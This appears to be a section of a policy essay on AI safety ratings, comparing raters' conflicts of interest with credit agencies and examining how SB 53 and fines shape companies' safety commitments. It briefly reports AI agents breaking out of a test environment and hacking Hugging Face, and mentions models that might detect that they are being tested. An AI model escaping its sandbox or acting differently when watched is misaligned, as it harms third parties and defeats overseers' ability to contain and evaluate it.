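A company can't avoid a low grade by refusing to take part if the rater grades it anyway. Mistral didn't answer the Future of Life Institute's survey and came last in the AI Safety Index. It told Axios that the Index penalises companies like itself that let customers download a model and add their own safety controls. This criticism may be fair for some benchmarks but not for the overall ranking, because Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek also release downloadable models and all scored higher. Refusals may become rarer. Max Tegmark, the Institute's chair, told Axios that companies had little or no interest in the survey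 at first, whereas five of the nine companies answered the latest one.

### When the rated company pays

Credit ratings are the best-known example of how a rater's source of income can create a conflict of interest. Agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. They originally sold their ratings to investors, but in the early 1970s they started charging bond issuers instead.

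Moody's began charging bond issuers for ratings in 1970 and Standard & Poor's in 1974, so researchers could compare the two agencies. In a 2012 paper, Jiang, Stanford and Xie found that Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's to the same bonds while only Moody's charged issuers. After Standard & Poor's began charging issuers too, its ratings rose to about the same level as Moody's.

Mortgage securities made the conflict worse. A bank could ask several agencies for a preliminary opinion and hire only the most generous. It could also use an agency's own rating model to adjust a package of loans until it just qualified for the top grade, triple-A. According to the commission that Congress set up to investigate the 2008 crisis, Moody's gave a triple-A to about 30 mortgage securities every working day in 2006 and later downgraded 83% of them. The ratings failed partly because the agencies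 badly underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide, a mistake they might have made whoever paid them.

None of the main AI raters works quite like the credit rating agencies, where a bank could take its money to a more lenient agency each time a product needed a grade. MLCommons comes closest, since companies that sponsored its benchmark could choose to have their systems included. OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic help fund the Youth AI Safety Institute, but they can't take their money to a more lenient rater for each product. SaferAI's help with G42's framework is a different kind of conflict of interest. American regulators have banned the equivalent in finance, so a credit agency may no longer advise an issuer on how to get a particular rating and then issue that rating.

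AI developers have less reason than bond issuers to shop for good grades because no bank or law requires them to have one. If governments made a grade a condition for selling a model, and developers could choose who gave it, their incentives would be much more like those of bond issuers.

### Firm promises and fines

SaferAI gives more points for "we will" than for "we may consider". California's SB 53 gives companies a reason to choose the vaguer wording, because a vague promise is harder to break. The law firm Jones Day (2025) notes that the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including when a large developer doesn't comply with the law's framework requirements.

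A developer can promise that outside experts *will* test its safeguards or write only that they *may*. xAI switched from roughly the first wording to the second in 2025, and its lower score for external audit reduced its SaferAI rating by one percentage point. A developer that keeps the firm wording could face a penalty of up to $1 million for skipping a single test, although Stelling and colleagues point out that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation.

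The fine alone gives companies little reason to write vaguely. The strictest parts of SB 53 apply to developers with revenue of more than $500 million a year, so the maximum fine of $1 million is less than 0.2% of their revenue. Lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million, according to a California Assembly analysis.

Older laws could cost companies more. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state is relying on its Unfair Competition Law, which covers unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack*). The attorney general, Rob Bonta, also calls OpenAI's safety promises deceptive and wants the company to give up any profits from the practices at issue (Boone, 2026, *California sues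 OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. If the state wins, company lawyers will have a strong reason to remove confident sentences from safety documents.

OpenAI has already used unclear wording as a defence. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused it of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without the safeguards that OpenAI's own safety framework required for a model with high hacking ability. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI disputed this reading of the framework but called the framework's wording "ambiguous". Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports OpenAI's explanation that the safeguards were meant only for models that could also work independently for long periods.

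Later in the year, more precise wording exposed OpenAI to an accusation that outsiders could not have made about a vaguer promise. In May 2026 it published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53, which committed it to placing each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers, including loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no tiers in the system cards for OpenAI's next three major releases. The Midas Project alleged at least three violations. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied, and pointed out that it had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework.

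A company could also avoid the conflict by writing two documents, with ambitious promises in the voluntary framework that raters read and modest ones in the framework that California enforces. Anthropic has a voluntary policy and a separate compliance document, and SaferAI rated the voluntary policy because it was more comprehensive. Anthropic says it separated them because laws define terms such as "catastrophic risk" differently, and nothing suggests that it did so to improve its score. SB 53's ban on misleading statements might apply to a company that made ambitious promises in one document and ignored them.

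### Why developers weakened their promises to pause

The dates only partly support the idea that fear of fines led companies to soften their pause commitments in 2025 and 2026. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and xAI softened its framework that August. Both changes came before California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September, although the companies may have expected the law, and EU rules for large AI models had taken effect in August. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause on 24 February 2026, less than eight weeks after the California law took effect, but it had published its separate compliance document two months earlier.

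Anthropic's main public reason was competition. It argued that the danger depends on what all developers do, and that if it paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It still recommends the stronger protections for the whole industry, but it won't commit to adopting them on its own. The weakness of this argument is that every company can make it. Stelling and colleagues warn that when several developers measure their risk against one another's, their standards could fall together.

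Another reason, according to GovAI, is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to conclude that a model had reached a dangerous level of ability, because it would then have had to adopt very costly protections or pause. SaferAI awards points for a firm promise to pause, yet such a promise can make a company's own risk assessments less honest.

GovAI's researchers were at first mostly negative about the change. They thought it made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking an explicit promise would have damaged its reputation. They later became more positive, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. The old policy also let Anthropic lower its protections if competitors didn't match them. On balance, they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. If they are right, SaferAI gave Anthropic points partly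 for a promise that nobody should have relied on.

Companies have little reason to admit that their lawyers asked for softer wording, so their stated reasons can't rule out liability as a motive. But competition explains more of the timing. The ratings did little to deter the companies. Anthropic stood to lose less than two points at SaferAI for dropping its promise, and it still came first in the next AI Safety Index.

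### Countermeasures and what they cost

**Secret and changing tests** make it harder to train for the questions, but secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the questions are any good. Secrecy weakens with use, because a rater who tests a chatbot online sends every question to the developer's computers, where the developer could keep a copy unless it has agreed not to. New questions solve that problem but make it harder to compare one year with the next. A rater can limit this by running the old and new tests side by side for one edition, which roughly doubles the work. Raters also need some prompts that look like ordinary use, so that models are less likely to detect the test. Ideally these are adapted from real conversations, which raises privacy concerns.

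Audits can reveal whether a company follows its written policies. Anthropic has an outside party check each year whether it has followed its main procedural commitments. However, GovAI notes that Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a risk report only when the model is extremely capable and Anthropic has heavily redacted the report. Wider audits would need people with technical skill and access to trade secrets, and an auditor hired by the company it audits has the same conflict of interest as a credit rating agency paid by the bond issuers it rates.

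Governments could check companies' claims instead. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, describes California's SB 53 as a law that trusts companies to design their own safety practices and lets public bodies verify their claims. California must still decide how detailed the companies' frameworks have to be. If it demanded specifics, vague wording would lose much of its legal advantage. But governments and AI companies compete for the same few experts. Of the people who worked on the Carnegie report, one has since joined Anthropic, another OpenAI and a third the California office that handles reports under the law.

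Incident records would show harm that good documents and test scores miss, but only if companies have to report it. The Hugging Face hack did not trigger any disclosure rule, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI has since asked California to extend the law, SB 53, to models still in training. Pho's *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote SB 53, considers it a mistake that the law did not cover the hack. Lawmakers had narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, which leaves out many near misses.

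If a rater simply counts incidents, a company can also raise its grade by monitoring its models less closely, because it will find fewer incidents. Such a rating penalizes companies that monitor carefully. Raters could reduce this problem by giving credit for incidents that a company finds and reports itself, and taking off more points for those that outsiders discover first.

Penalties for false statements make it riskier for a company to publish a flattering account of its own safety. SB 53 has such a rule, but it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Without that exemption, companies would have even more reason to publish as little as possible. Raters can discourage silence better than a court can, because they can give a company no points for it. This would work best if they graded the legally enforceable document alongside any voluntary one, so that vague wording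 would lower a company's rating and broken promises would be penalized in court.
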